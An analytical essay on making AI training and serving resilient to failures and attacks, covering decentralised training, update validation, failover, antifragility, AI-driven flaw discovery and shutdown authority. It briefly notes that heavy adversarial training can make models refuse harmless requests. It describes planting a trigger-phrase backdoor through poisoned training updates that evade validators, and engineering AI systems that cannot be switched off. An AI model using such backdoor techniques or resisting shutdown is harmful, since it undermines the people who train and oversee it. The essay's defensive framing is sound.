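Eight groups do as well with 1.2 million chips as a single group with 150,000, because a failure interrupts only an eighth of the chips. The researchers also trained a 5-billion-weight model under these simulated failures, and it scored about as well as one trained synchronously.

These simulations, like Baran's, assume that failures are independent, but a missile or a shared software bug would cause related failures. The companion article, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), describes a test closer to the loss of a data centre. Engineers disabled entire groups during training. The other groups continued, and the disabled ones later rejoined.

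The synchroniser is the obvious target for an attacker. It runs on ordinary processors, so it is less likely to break down than thousands of AI chips, but keeping it all in one building would create a single point of failure. Losing it would not destroy the model, because every group has a full copy and could keep training alone for a time. However, the extra copies raise the risk of theft.

### Training across a company's own sites

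Large companies have trained models across several sites for years. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra across multiple data centres. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the company's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta as a network that supports one job. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) says the design can connect hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips.

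Joining sites in this way can make a training run less resilient. Suppose each of two sites is down 1% of the time, independently of the other. A synchronous job that needs both sites is stopped about 2% of the time, twice as much as a job at one site. A job that can continue at either site is stopped only 0.01% of the time, although it runs at half speed when one site is down. Fast links between sites are therefore little evidence of resilience unless the owner also explains what happens when one site stops responding.

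Google has the best published evidence of a looser arrangement. Douillard reports that Google trained a model of 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and did so more than 20 times faster than synchronous methods would have. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for synchronous training. Models trained with the method averaged 64.1% on a set of standard tests, against 64.4% for models trained synchronously. A model of 12 billion weights is small by 2026 standards, so these results do not establish that the method works for the largest models.

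Some parts of training are easier to spread across sites. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that score best. The machines that write the attempts can use a version of the model that is a few updates old, so they don't have to synchronize with the machines that change the weights. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, which used more than 800 machines this way to improve an existing model of 32 billion weights. If some of these machines go offline, training can continue with fewer attempts to learn from.

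### Training over the public internet

Volunteers and small companies have gone further and trained models on machines that belong to different owners. These are the main runs of 2026:

| Run | Weights | Participants | Training text (tokens) | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | About 17 at a time, each with at least 8 chips | 1.1 trillion | Computing 94.5% of the time |
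| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 330 machines | 500 billion | 63% of a data centre's |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 48 chips in five data centres | 1.1 billion | 65% of a data centre's speed while training |

The efficiency figures measure different things. Covenant-72B's 94.5% is the share of time participants spent computing, as they computed for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds. Lidin and colleagues give a limit of 110 megabits a second for each participant's uploads, but a compressed update of about two gigabytes would take over two minutes to upload at that speed. The limit may have applied to each chip, in which case participants needed much faster connections. Orion-100B's 65% leaves out the exchanges, which took a further 18% of the total time.

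In Covenant-72B, every participant held the whole model, so only people with very expensive machines could join. Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B divided the model's layers into stages held by different participants. No participant has all the weights, so none can steal the model alone, but every batch of text has to pass through every stage.

Losing one stage would stop the whole line, so several machines do the work of each stage. Orion-100B had 16 stages with three machines at each. Suppose each machine has a 10% chance of being out of action. If the machines formed three fixed lines, the chance that at least one line was complete would be 46%. If a batch could go to any working machine at each stage, the chance of a complete path would be 98.4%. Both Orion-100B and Pluralis-8B choose paths this way, for the same reason that Baran rejected routes fixed in advance.

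Pluralis-8B tested this as machines joined 669 times and left 607 times over 40 days. Its results stayed close to those of a comparable run in one data centre. In separate tests on a smaller model, training got worse only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in an exchange, and it recovered fully once the system removed the failing machines. Pluralis, the company behind the project, had earlier used more than 1,700 consumer chips to train a model with 7.5 billion weights.

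Training runs with machines spread across many sites still relied on some central components. One program admitted all newcomers to Pluralis-8B. Participants in Covenant-72B exchanged updates through storage at Cloudflare, so an outage there could have stopped the exchanges even if all their machines were working.

All these runs are far behind the leading laboratories. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight per token. By that rule, Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, 18 times as many as Pluralis-8B and over 700 times as many as Orion-100B, although Orion-100B is the largest model of the three. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz calls the run a test of the system and says his team stopped it after two days to save money. At its speed of 9,000 tokens a second, training on 2 trillion tokens, a common amount for a model of that size, would take about seven years. Cruz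 also says the run is the largest of its kind that he knows of, but 0G, a rival company, says its DiLoCoX system reached 107 billion weights in 2025.

Covenant-72B is the strongest finished model of the three. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023. It did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on some tests of common sense. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

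In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computing used for leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within Epoch AI's range for such runs, so it did not narrow the gap. The computing used in internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, and at those rates internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely before 2030. It expects the main obstacle to be gathering enough chips, since compression could probably make up for slow connections. Covenant-72B used about 160 chips at a time. Epoch AI estimated that the largest sites of late 2025 had about 300,000 H100-equivalents each, and Colossus 2 now has nearly 1.5 million.

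For now, training over the public internet could keep useful open models in development if large data centres were lost, but it could not replace those data centres. The gap between the two also affects how governments might regulate training.

### Removing the most central nodes on purpose

Pluralis-8B lost machines because their owners left, but in *Robustness of Decentralised Learning to Nodes and Data Disruption* (2024), Palmieri, Boldrini and colleagues chose which machines to remove. They simulated 100 nodes in a network with hubs, like the networks Albert and colleagues had attacked. Each node had its own images and a full copy of a small model for classifying them. It trained its copy on those images and repeatedly averaged it with the copies of its direct neighbours, without a central coordinator.

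Once the nodes had reached a set level of accuracy, the researchers removed the most central ones, which split the network into one large group, some smaller groups and some isolated nodes. They tried this when the central nodes held no images, when they held some, and when they held far more than the other nodes. Accuracy in the largest surviving group barely fell. Even isolated nodes lost at most 10% to 20%, and they did much better than nodes that had been isolated from the start.

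The hubs mattered less here than in the earlier attacks on the internet's map because each node already had a copy of the model. A broken network cannot deliver a message, but a node's copy stays useful as long as the node has a little data of its own to keep training it. This is close to Clark's fate-sharing, since a node's model is lost only if the node itself is lost.

The experiment used small models to sort images, which is much easier than training a large language model. Its result applies to methods like DiLoCo but not to those that split a model into stages, like Orion-100B, because a node that holds one stage has nothing useful by itself. The experiment also measured accuracy instead of training time. After a real attack, the surviving nodes might have a sound model but need months longer to finish training it.

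### Detecting corrupted updates

DiLoCo handles sites that stop sending updates well, but a site that keeps sending bad updates is a different problem. Doyle and colleagues would say that such a site "fails on" instead of "failing off". The cause may be a broken machine, a participant who wants a reward without doing the work, or an attacker who wants to damage the model. When Cruz's team opened an earlier version of its system to the public in June 2025, it collapsed almost immediately under overload and attacks. The team rented the machines for the Orion-100B run and still lists admitting untrusted participants as future work.

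Simple averaging gives no protection. If 19 participants report a difference of 0.1 for some weight and one reports −100, the average is −4.9, and a single participant has overruled all the others. Covenant-72B, which anyone with suitable machines could join, used a program called a validator to decide which updates to include:

1. It checks every participant for basic faults, such as being offline or working from an outdated copy of the model.
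2. It applies some participants' updates to the model one at a time and measures whether the model gets better at predicting a small sample of text.
3. It compares the improvement on the text it assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. If the other text improves more, the participant may have copied someone else's work, and it receives a negative score.
4. It keeps a ranking over many rounds, so that one lucky or unlucky sample does not decide the matter, and chooses up to 20 updates.
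5. It scales the chosen updates so that none has much more influence than a typical one.

On average, about 24 participants submitted updates in each round, and the validator used about 17. The scaling in the last step limits the damage from anything the earlier checks miss. In the example above, it would reduce the false −100 to about −0.1 and bring the average to 0.09, close to the honest value. But if ten of 20 participants sent such false values, they would cancel the progress, and one person may be able to register many identities.

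The validator tests only some of the participants in each round. If it tests a random quarter of them, a participant who sends bad updates in one round has a 75% chance of escaping the test, but the chance of escaping every test falls to about 6% over ten such rounds.

A subtle attacker could train the model on the assigned text but also teach it to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a certain rare phrase. The update would improve the model's predictions on nearly any sample of ordinary text, so the validator would give it a good score. No simple check can detect this the way one can detect a damaged packet, because honest participants training on different text also produce different updates.

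Agora instead checks that each newcomer is running the approved software. 0G relies on proofs from secure hardware, similar to the confidential computing that RAND recommends for model weights. These methods make it harder to fake an update, but they do not help if the approved software trains on poisoned text. A company that owns all its sites faces much less risk from strangers, but it should still test the updates from each site, because an intruder at one could otherwise alter the model at all of them.

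### Serving a model from several sites

A finished model is much easier to spread across sites than a training run. Each site can hold a full copy, and users' questions don't depend on one another, so the sites don't need to exchange data to answer them. If one site fails, the service can send that site's users to another (failover).

Users sometimes notice the change. An answer half written when the site failed is lost, and the new site must reprocess the whole conversation before replying. AI agents' tasks need more care. If an agent's request to pay a bill reached the bank just before the failure, a second attempt could pay it again. The usual remedy is to number each action so that the bank can recognise and ignore a repeat, just as a computer receiving a file discards packets it already has.

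Failover also needs spare chips at the surviving sites. Suppose three sites can each answer 130 requests a second and users send 300 in total. If one site fails, the other two can answer only 260, and the service has to refuse 40. If it accepted all 300, the queues would keep growing and every user would wait longer, as happened at the DNS root site in Amsterdam in 2015.

This reserve could be cheaper if it were also used for training. In an experiment by Douillard, Rush and colleagues, extra chips joined a training run for part of the time, as if they were idle at night. Four groups of chips were always available, and up to 16 were available at times. For the same total computing, training took 62% as long as with four groups alone, compared with 80% for the synchronous method. A company could therefore train on its spare serving capacity and take it back when a site fails. Training would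 slow down until the emergency ended, but users would keep their service.

Smaller models can help the remaining sites answer more requests. If a smaller model needs a fifth of the computing for each answer, the two surviving sites in the example could answer all 300 requests, 250 with the full model and 50 with the smaller one. If a second site failed, the last one could still answer them all, about 87 with the full model and 213 with the smaller. The company has to load and test the smaller model beforehand and decide which requests most need the full one.

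A small model close to the user also helps when the link to the data centre is down. *Intelligence Delivery Network* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would place models at four levels: large cloud sites, regional sites, small sites near users, and users' own machines. The largest models would stay in the cloud, while the lower levels would hold smaller versions for common tasks such as translation. The system would send each request to a place that could handle it, taking account of speed, cost and privacy, and would move models as demand changed or machines failed. The sites would belong to different owners, so no single controller would run the whole system. Under the proposal, each owner would be expected to work out where best to put the models.

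A hospital with such a system could keep dictation and translation running on a computer in the building during an outage, while harder questions waited. Unlike a slow internet connection, which users notice at once, a weaker model may give wrong answers that look right. The software should therefore tell users when it has switched to the smaller model, and it should stop agents from taking actions that nobody has tested that model on.

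## Whether attacks make the system stronger

Failover can return a service to its state before an attack. A bolder claim is that attacks have improved the internet, because each one exposed a weakness that engineers then fixed. If that is right, a system that suffers frequent small attacks could end up safer than one that nobody attacks.

### A mathematical test for antifragility

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, coined the word "antifragile" for things that gain from shocks. Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, gave the idea a mathematical form that depends on which way a curve bends. Let *f*(*x*) be the outcome for a system after a shock of size *x*, with benefits counted as positive and harm as negative. The curve is convex if

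½*f*(*x* + *d*) + ½*f*(*x* − *d*) > *f*(*x*).

A system with a convex response curve gains more when one shock is larger by *d* than it loses when another is smaller by *d*, so it does better if shocks vary. A fragile system has a concave curve and does worse if they vary.

Suppose the harm from an attack equals the square of its size. Ten attacks of size 1 then do 10 units of harm in total, while one attack of size 10 does 100. Average harm equals the square of the average size plus the variance in size, so a defender who plans only for an attack of average size underestimates average harm by that variance.

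Taleb and Douady argue that anything that has lasted a long time must respond to harm in roughly this way, with small shocks doing disproportionately less damage than large ones. The earth has close to 8,000 tiny earthquakes a day. If each did its proportional share of the damage of a large one, together they would have brought down every building long ago. The internet likewise loses packets and links all day with little effect. We would expect any old structure, even a fragile one, to survive such small failures, so the internet's survival is not evidence that it gains from them.

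Internet equipment is fragile under overload because delays grow faster than the load. In the simplest model of a queue, response time is proportional to 1/(1 − load), so a server at 80% load takes five times as long to answer as an idle one. If the load instead alternates evenly between 70% and 90%, the server takes 3.3 times as long at the lower load and ten times as long at the higher. These average 6.7, so a varying load is worse than a steady one with the same average. An attack that raises the load from 90% to 99% multiplies the response time by ten.

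Any gain in strength from attacks has to come from what people do between them. Suppose the loss from an attack is *c* times the square of its size, and *c* starts at 1. An attack of size 3 causes a loss of 9. The owner then makes a repair that adds 2 to the loss but halves *c*, so a later attack of size 10 causes a loss of 50 instead of 100. The total is 61. Without the first attack, an owner who made no repair would lose 100, while one who made the repair anyway would lose only 52. The first attack therefore helps only if it prompts a repair that the owner would otherwise have put off.

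Taleb and Douady's definition is also stricter than the everyday one because it rules out fragility to large losses. A network that grew stronger after many small attacks but collapsed in the next big one would not meet it.

### The response to the Morris worm

The worm Robert Morris released in November 1988 did far more harm than its purpose required because of a design mistake. Each new copy checked whether the machine already had one. Morris feared that administrators would fake a positive answer, so he made one copy in seven stay even when the answer was yes. Machines filled up with copies and slowed to a halt.

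Researchers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analyzed the Morris worm and sent out fixes within days. On the first morning, one of Morris's friends had posted instructions for stopping it, but overloaded and disconnected machines delayed the message. Many sites had protected themselves by disconnecting from the network, which also cut them off from the fixes.

Most of the lasting changes were institutional. The US Defense Department's research agency quickly set up the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University to collect reports of flaws and warn the people affected. A court convicted Morris in 1990 under a recent law against computer fraud. Developers patched the programs he had exploited, but TCP/IP did not change.

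The same type of flaw also persisted. The Morris worm spread partly through a buffer overflow, in which a program accepts more data than it has room for and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. Code Red used the same type of error in 2001, and so did Slammer in 2003. Engineers had fixed particular holes and created an organisation to find more, but they had not changed the way programmers wrote software.

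A crisis that involved no attacker changed the internet's protocols. In October 1986, congestion cut the speed of a link between two sites in Berkeley from 32,000 bits a second to 40, because computers kept resending lost packets into a network already full. Van Jacobson and Michael Karels wrote new rules for TCP that make a sender slow down when packets go missing. Each computer that used them reduced the risk of congestion for everyone. This is the better example of an architecture that improved under stress, though people still had to diagnose the fault and persuade others to install the fix.

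### Microsoft's overhaul and who paid for it

In a January 2002 memo, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features. According to Scott Shapiro's history of hacking, *Fancy Bear Goes Phishing*, which Healey quotes, 8,500 employees then stopped developing Windows features for two months while security engineers retrained them. The results took time to reach customers, who were still running older code. Slammer struck a year after the memo, and another worm, Blaster, struck seven months after that. In 2004 a free update to Windows XP turned on its firewall by default, which protected people who had never thought about security.

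Healey says the overhaul made the whole internet less vulnerable, as did the growth of a security industry that sold layers of defence. Worms no longer determined the day-to-day work of security teams as they had when Healey was at an investment bank, but they did not disappear. In 2017 WannaCry spread around the world through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

Customers bore most of the losses from these attacks. Healey cites an estimate by Tom Johansmeyer that the worms of 1999 to 2004 caused more than $250 billion of losses in 2025 dollars. Microsoft's retraining took two months' work by 8,500 people, or about 1,400 years of labour. Assuming $300,000 per person per year, that comes to some $425 million, less than a five-hundredth of the losses. The retraining was only part of what Microsoft spent, and nobody can say how many worms it would have prevented if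 it had come in 1998. Even so, the repair seems to have cost far less than the damage, and Microsoft seems to have delayed it because others bore most of that damage. Healey says companies and policymakers had to push Microsoft into acting.

Taleb and Douady describe natural selection as antifragile because a harsh environment favours robust species and eliminates the rest. This improves the population as a whole but doesn't help the species that are eliminated. Similarly, worm attacks had made the internet safer in some ways by 2005, but that did not make up for the losses of a company that had been unable to do business for a week.

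### Deliberate failures at Netflix

Around 2010, engineers at Netflix, which was moving its video service to AWS, wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that randomly switched off the company's own working machines. It ran during office hours so that staff would be there to see what broke. Programmers who knew that any machine might be switched off had a reason to write software that could keep working without it. Netflix later built tools to simulate the loss of an availability zone and of a whole region.

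A failure of AWS's load balancers in Virginia disrupted Netflix on Christmas Eve 2012. The company then began serving its American customers from two regions and practised moving them between the two. When DynamoDB failed in Virginia in September 2015, Netflix moved its traffic elsewhere and its customers experienced only a brief disruption.

Netflix's drills are the clearest case of a system that gained from stress. With the drills, unlike the worms, Netflix chose the size of the shock, and it both paid for the tests and received most of the benefit. If harm grows as the square of a shock's size, Netflix was accepting many losses of 1 in the hope of avoiding a shock ten times as large, which would cause a loss of 100. But the drills worked only because Netflix had bought capacity in a second region, and they covered only the failures its engineers had thought of. Losing a randomly chosen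 machine is also a much easier test than losing one chosen by an intelligent attacker.

### The dispute over who has the advantage

If defenders always learned more from attacks than attackers did, successful attacks should have become harder over time. In 2010 William Lynn, then US deputy defence secretary, saw no sign of this. He wrote in *Defending a New Domain* (2010) that "the offense has the upper hand" in cyberspace for structural reasons: the internet's designers wanted it to be collaborative, quick to expand and open to new technology, and gave security and identity management a lower priority. This is consistent with Clark's list of goals, which included neither.

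Lynn's best-known evidence is weaker. In a speech reported by the Pentagon in *Lynn*, he compared defensive software of 5 to 10 million lines of code with malicious programs that averaged 170 lines. But the length of a program is a poor measure of what defense or attack costs. A security company writes its product once and sells it to millions of customers, while an attacker has to find a flaw, choose targets and avoid arrest as well as write the program.

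Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, examined how the balance between attackers and defenders changes as both invest more. They used contest success functions, which calculate each side's chance of winning from how much both sides invest. In their models of ground invasions and of undiscovered software flaws, extra investment favours the attacker at first, then the defender once both sides invest enough.

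A simplified version for software shows why. Suppose an attacker and a defender each independently find a share *p* of a program's flaws, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can then use the flaws it found and the defender missed, a share *p*(1 − *p*) of the total. As *p* increases, this share rises to a quarter when each side finds half the flaws, then falls towards zero. If the defender fixes only a share *q* of the flaws it finds, the attacker can use a share *p*(1 − *pq*) of the total.

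| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable if the defender fixes one in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 47% |
| 90% | 9% | 80% |
| 99% | 1% | 87% |

If the defender fixes less than half of the flaws it finds, more searching by both sides always gives the attacker more flaws to use. This is probably too pessimistic, because the formula assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. Two sides that search with similar AI models will tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who searches first and repairs promptly does better than the formula suggests.

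Defenders can also add barriers. If each of three independent layers lets through one attack in 100, one attack in a million gets past all three, and a fourth layer would offset a hundredfold increase in attacks. This helps companies that can afford four layers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about organisations that lag behind in security, points out that a shortage of skilled people used to limit the number of attacks, and that AI could remove that limit.

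Healey argues that the balance between flaws and deception in attacks has shifted over time. Until the early 2000s, attackers mostly relied on widespread flaws, and deception mattered mainly to a few patient spies. Then software improved and professional criminals and intelligence agencies arrived, so deception became more important for attackers who wanted to stay hidden for months. Attackers still used flaws to hit thousands of targets at once. He expects AI to bring back something like the earlier period, perhaps followed by a better one in which defenders have found and fixed most of the flaws.

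Another review, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and examined how AI might change each. It concluded that the subject has too many sides for a single answer. That seems right in general, but a more definite answer is possible for the race between finding flaws and fixing them.

### AI that finds software flaws

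Searching for flaws by machine once required a specialised supercomputer. Healey writes that Mayhem, the winner of a US government hacking contest for machines, found nearly 14,000 flaws in a version of the Linux operating system and narrowed them down to 250 new ones. Now anyone who can pay for an AI model can use it for such work. Healey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview turned known flaws into eight different working attacks in a few hours, for well under $20,000.

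Organisations take an average of 243 days to install a patch, by Healey's figures. When attackers needed ten months to start using a disclosed flaw, an organisation taking the average time would have installed the patch about two months before the first attack. Attackers now need only three hours, so the same organisation would install it about eight months after attacks began.

Attackers use only a small share of disclosed flaws. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) quotes Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck, who counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026 and knew of attacks that used 1,363 of them. An organisation that quickly patches the right 1.4% can therefore leave many others for later. But that percentage may rise if attacks become easier to carry out, and it is hard to predict which flaws attackers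 will choose.

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start. It gave access to Mythos Preview to about 50 partners whose software much of the world depends on, before releasing a model of that kind to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

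Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The scan found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 90.6% were real flaws, but only 62.4% were both real and high or critical.

Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down its reporting. A low count was expected at that stage because the reports were recent and software makers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. The share was no higher by 2 November, when Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches, or about one in eight.

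VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, is much less impressed. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that Anthropic's detailed ledger listed 37,966 findings and marked only 217 as fixed, a third of the number on Anthropic's own dashboard. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws. An earlier post, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), compared severity ratings for the same findings and found that Claude had rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier also complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release enough detail for outsiders to judge.

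Even if these criticisms halve the number of serious flaws, it is still large. VulnCheck also argues that attackers have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it attributes to Anthropic. This could mean that the flaws are of little use to attackers, but it could equally mean that maintainers fixed them in time, which was the purpose of the project.

Firms that used a related Anthropic tool on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these firms owned the software they were repairing, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The shortage is therefore of people with the time and authority to make repairs, and finding more flaws makes it worse. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd, 2026) reports that security experts still saw repair as the bottleneck in October, when Anthropic reorganised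 access to its models into three tiers.

### Repairs that cause failures, and central defence

Repairs can also do damage. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reported a record of more than 600 Microsoft fixes in July, and The Straits Times reported a monthly figure of over 1,200 by November. Yuval Itzchakov, a security executive, told The Straits Times that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

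In the same month, several American banks and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency had outages. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked the outages to badly installed patches, although The Straits Times described the causes as still unclear. Bank of America had assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that Mythos had exposed, but few hospitals or water companies could do the same.

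Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance expects the number of flaws discovered to peak and then fall as companies repair the underlying problems. He compares the process to closing a bridge to mend a crack. The comparison holds for old software with a limited number of flaws. For software that developers keep extending, discoveries will fall only if developers also add fewer new flaws than before. AI could help with this by checking code before release.

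The gap between rich and poor defenders is the main argument for centralised defence. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, an earlier essay by Healey, urges policymakers to copy the attackers' method and favour measures that protect many targets at once, such as the firewall in Windows XP. A cloud company that fixes its own servers protects all its customers, including those that would have taken 243 days to do it themselves.

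According to Healey, the benefits of AI defence will go mainly to the best-funded 1% of organisations and to those protected by a big provider. Industrial machinery, medical devices, satellites and home routers will mostly remain unprotected. Some of those devices control the power and cooling of data centres, so an AI company with excellent software security could still depend on equipment that nobody is patching. Central protection also carries the risks of relying on a shared provider and gives governments a way to switch it off.

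Governments can centralise the reporting of software flaws without centralising the defence against them. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house for such reports, though The Stack found that it looked much like a system the administration had discarded the year before. A clearing house would not write the patches, but it could spare maintainers from receiving the same report several times. Anthropic's ledger had already marked over 1,600 findings as duplicates by November.

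### AI systems that learn from attacks

Jin and Lee (2025) argue in *Position* that AI safety needs an antifragile approach, because a model that passes a fixed set of tests before release will meet new attacks afterwards. They want developers to keep exposing deployed systems to rare and hostile situations, in simulations or on a small scale, so that any failure is recoverable. They would add this to ordinary safeguards, which have to keep the system safe while it learns.

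The argument rests on the difference between the world and an AI system's model of it. The system picks the plan that is best according to its model. The robustness gap is the real value of the best plan minus the real value of the plan the system picked. Suppose a delivery agent believes that a short cut saves $5 a trip over the usual route, but doesn't know that each trip carries a 1% risk of a $1,000 accident. Accidents cost an average of $10 a trip, so the short cut loses $5 a trip overall. If the usual route is the best plan, the gap is $5 a trip. Experience corrects the mistake slowly, because the agent has a 61% chance of making 50 trips without an accident. A deliberate test that included the accident would correct it at once.

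Jin and Lee cite theorems showing that in any setting with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a mistaken model whose best plan is disastrous in reality. They conclude that catastrophic surprises are inevitable in complex systems, but the theorems establish only that no amount of complexity rules them out. How often they occur has to be measured. Tests in simulation are also limited, because a simulation contains only the hazards its designers put into it.

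The most common form of deliberate stress is red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a model so that its developer can fix the weaknesses they find. Jin and Lee note that new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) often appear within days of each update to its safeguards. This could mean that developers are patching individual prompts, much as engineers patched individual buffer overflows after 1988. A developer can check by leaving some kinds of attack out of the training and then testing the model on them. If the model resists only the attacks it has already seen, the training has fixed particular weaknesses without making it stronger in general. Heavy training against attacks can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

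When the victim of an attack shares what happened, others can protect themselves. Aviation is the usual example. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and other staff since 1976, and the regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report. AI companies have a weaker incentive to take part. Suppose 20 companies run the same serving software and an attack costs each victim $1 million. A victim that reports it might save the others $19 million, but it bears the embarrassment alone and gains nothing. Legal protection for those who report, or a duty to report, would address this. A detailed report also shows attackers how to repeat the attack. If they need only three hours to do so, the people who maintain the software should receive the details well before the public does.

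Madhavapeddy and colleagues want the internet to have a digital immune system, which would go further by detecting attacks and responding without waiting for people. Its hardest problem is false alarms. Suppose an AI service handles a billion requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks, and a detector catches 99% of attacks while wrongly flagging 0.1% of ordinary requests. It would raise about a million false alarms a day and 990 true ones, so blocking everything it flagged would turn away about 1,000 legitimate requests for each attack. Attackers could also cause it to disable healthy parts of the service, as AWS's automatic health checks did by accident in 2025. It would be safer to let the system slow down or isolate suspicious activity automatically, but have people decide on irreversible steps such as deleting data or revoking every agent's credentials.

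### Conditions for gaining from an attack

A system can gain from an attack only if it survives and people notice the attack, understand it, and make repairs. AWS customers in Bahrain who lost their only copy of their data did not meet the first condition, because nothing they learned could bring the data back. Stolen model weights are similar, since better security can protect the next model but can't undo the theft.

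Recent attacks on governments show how the other conditions fail. *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks* (Ma, 2026) describes a break-in at Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform, which staff discovered during an upgrade. According to the people who disclosed it, nobody yet knew who the intruders were, how far they had got or whether they had taken anything. The Air Force stopped moving applications to the platform and blocked updates to those already there. That may have been prudent, but it meant the attack was delaying the work that repairs depend on.

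Improving the weakest of these steps brings the largest gain. Suppose a company survives every attack, notices 80% of them, understands 80% of those it notices, and repairs the cause of one in eight of those it understands. It then learns a lasting lesson from 8% of attacks. Perfect detection and analysis would raise this to only 12.5%, while repairing the causes of half the attacks it understands would raise it to 32%.

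An AI company should therefore match the pace of its red-teaming to how fast its engineers can make repairs. A list of unrepaired findings is dangerous because attackers can use it as a guide. As of November 2026, more than 30,000 of the findings in Anthropic's ledger were not yet public. Many may be minor or mistaken, but anyone who stole the details could exploit the real ones before the maintainers had heard of them.

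## Resilience against attack and the power to switch off

Spare capacity, backups at several sites and training that can survive the loss of a data centre all make an AI system harder to stop. These features protect it against attackers, but they also get in the way when a court, a regulator or the system's own operator wants to shut it down. Engineers who copied the internet's resilience completely could build a system that nobody can switch off, even after it has begun to do harm.

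### Software that outlived its withdrawal

File-sharing networks became harder to shut down when they stopped relying on a central index. Napster, a music-sharing service, kept a central index of its users' files. Record companies sued it, and in July 2001 it closed its network to comply with a court order. Gnutella needed no index, because each user's computer passed searches on to its neighbours. AOL, which owned the company that wrote Gnutella, withdrew the program in March 2000, a day after its release. Thousands of people had already downloaded it, and other programmers soon worked out the protocol and wrote their own versions. In 2010 a court made LimeWire disable its popular Gnutella program, and a modified copy appeared within weeks. Courts could punish companies and drive away casual users, but they could not end the network.

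A service can in principle withstand fires and break-ins and still obey an authorised order to stop. But a command that can stop every copy of a model at once is a single point of failure. Anyone who steals the authority to give it can cause an outage that no number of spare sites would prevent.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, has made one of the best-known cases for decentralisation. Fortune (2023) describes his essay "My techno-optimism" as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but wanted society to choose which technologies to speed up. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls his philosophy "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". It favours technologies that help people defend themselves,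 such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, over those that help them do harm.

The reasoning is political as well as technical. Suppose that protecting a small bank from intruders costs $1 million a year and breaking in costs $10,000. Small banks cannot afford to protect themselves, so they have to rely on a large bank or the state, which gains power over them. If the costs are reversed, a small bank can protect itself and stay independent. When defence is cheap, society also doesn't have to decide in advance whom to trust with overwhelming force.

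Buterin fears concentrated power, and he fears that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) could destroy humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future. Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse* summarises his later essay "Balance of Power", in which he argues that economies of scale are growing faster than the forces that used to limit large governments and companies. His remedies include compulsory diffusion of technology and "adversarial interoperability", building products that work with a company's systems without its permission.

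The idea has had some practical influence. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin, the incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme for start-ups working on defensive technology.

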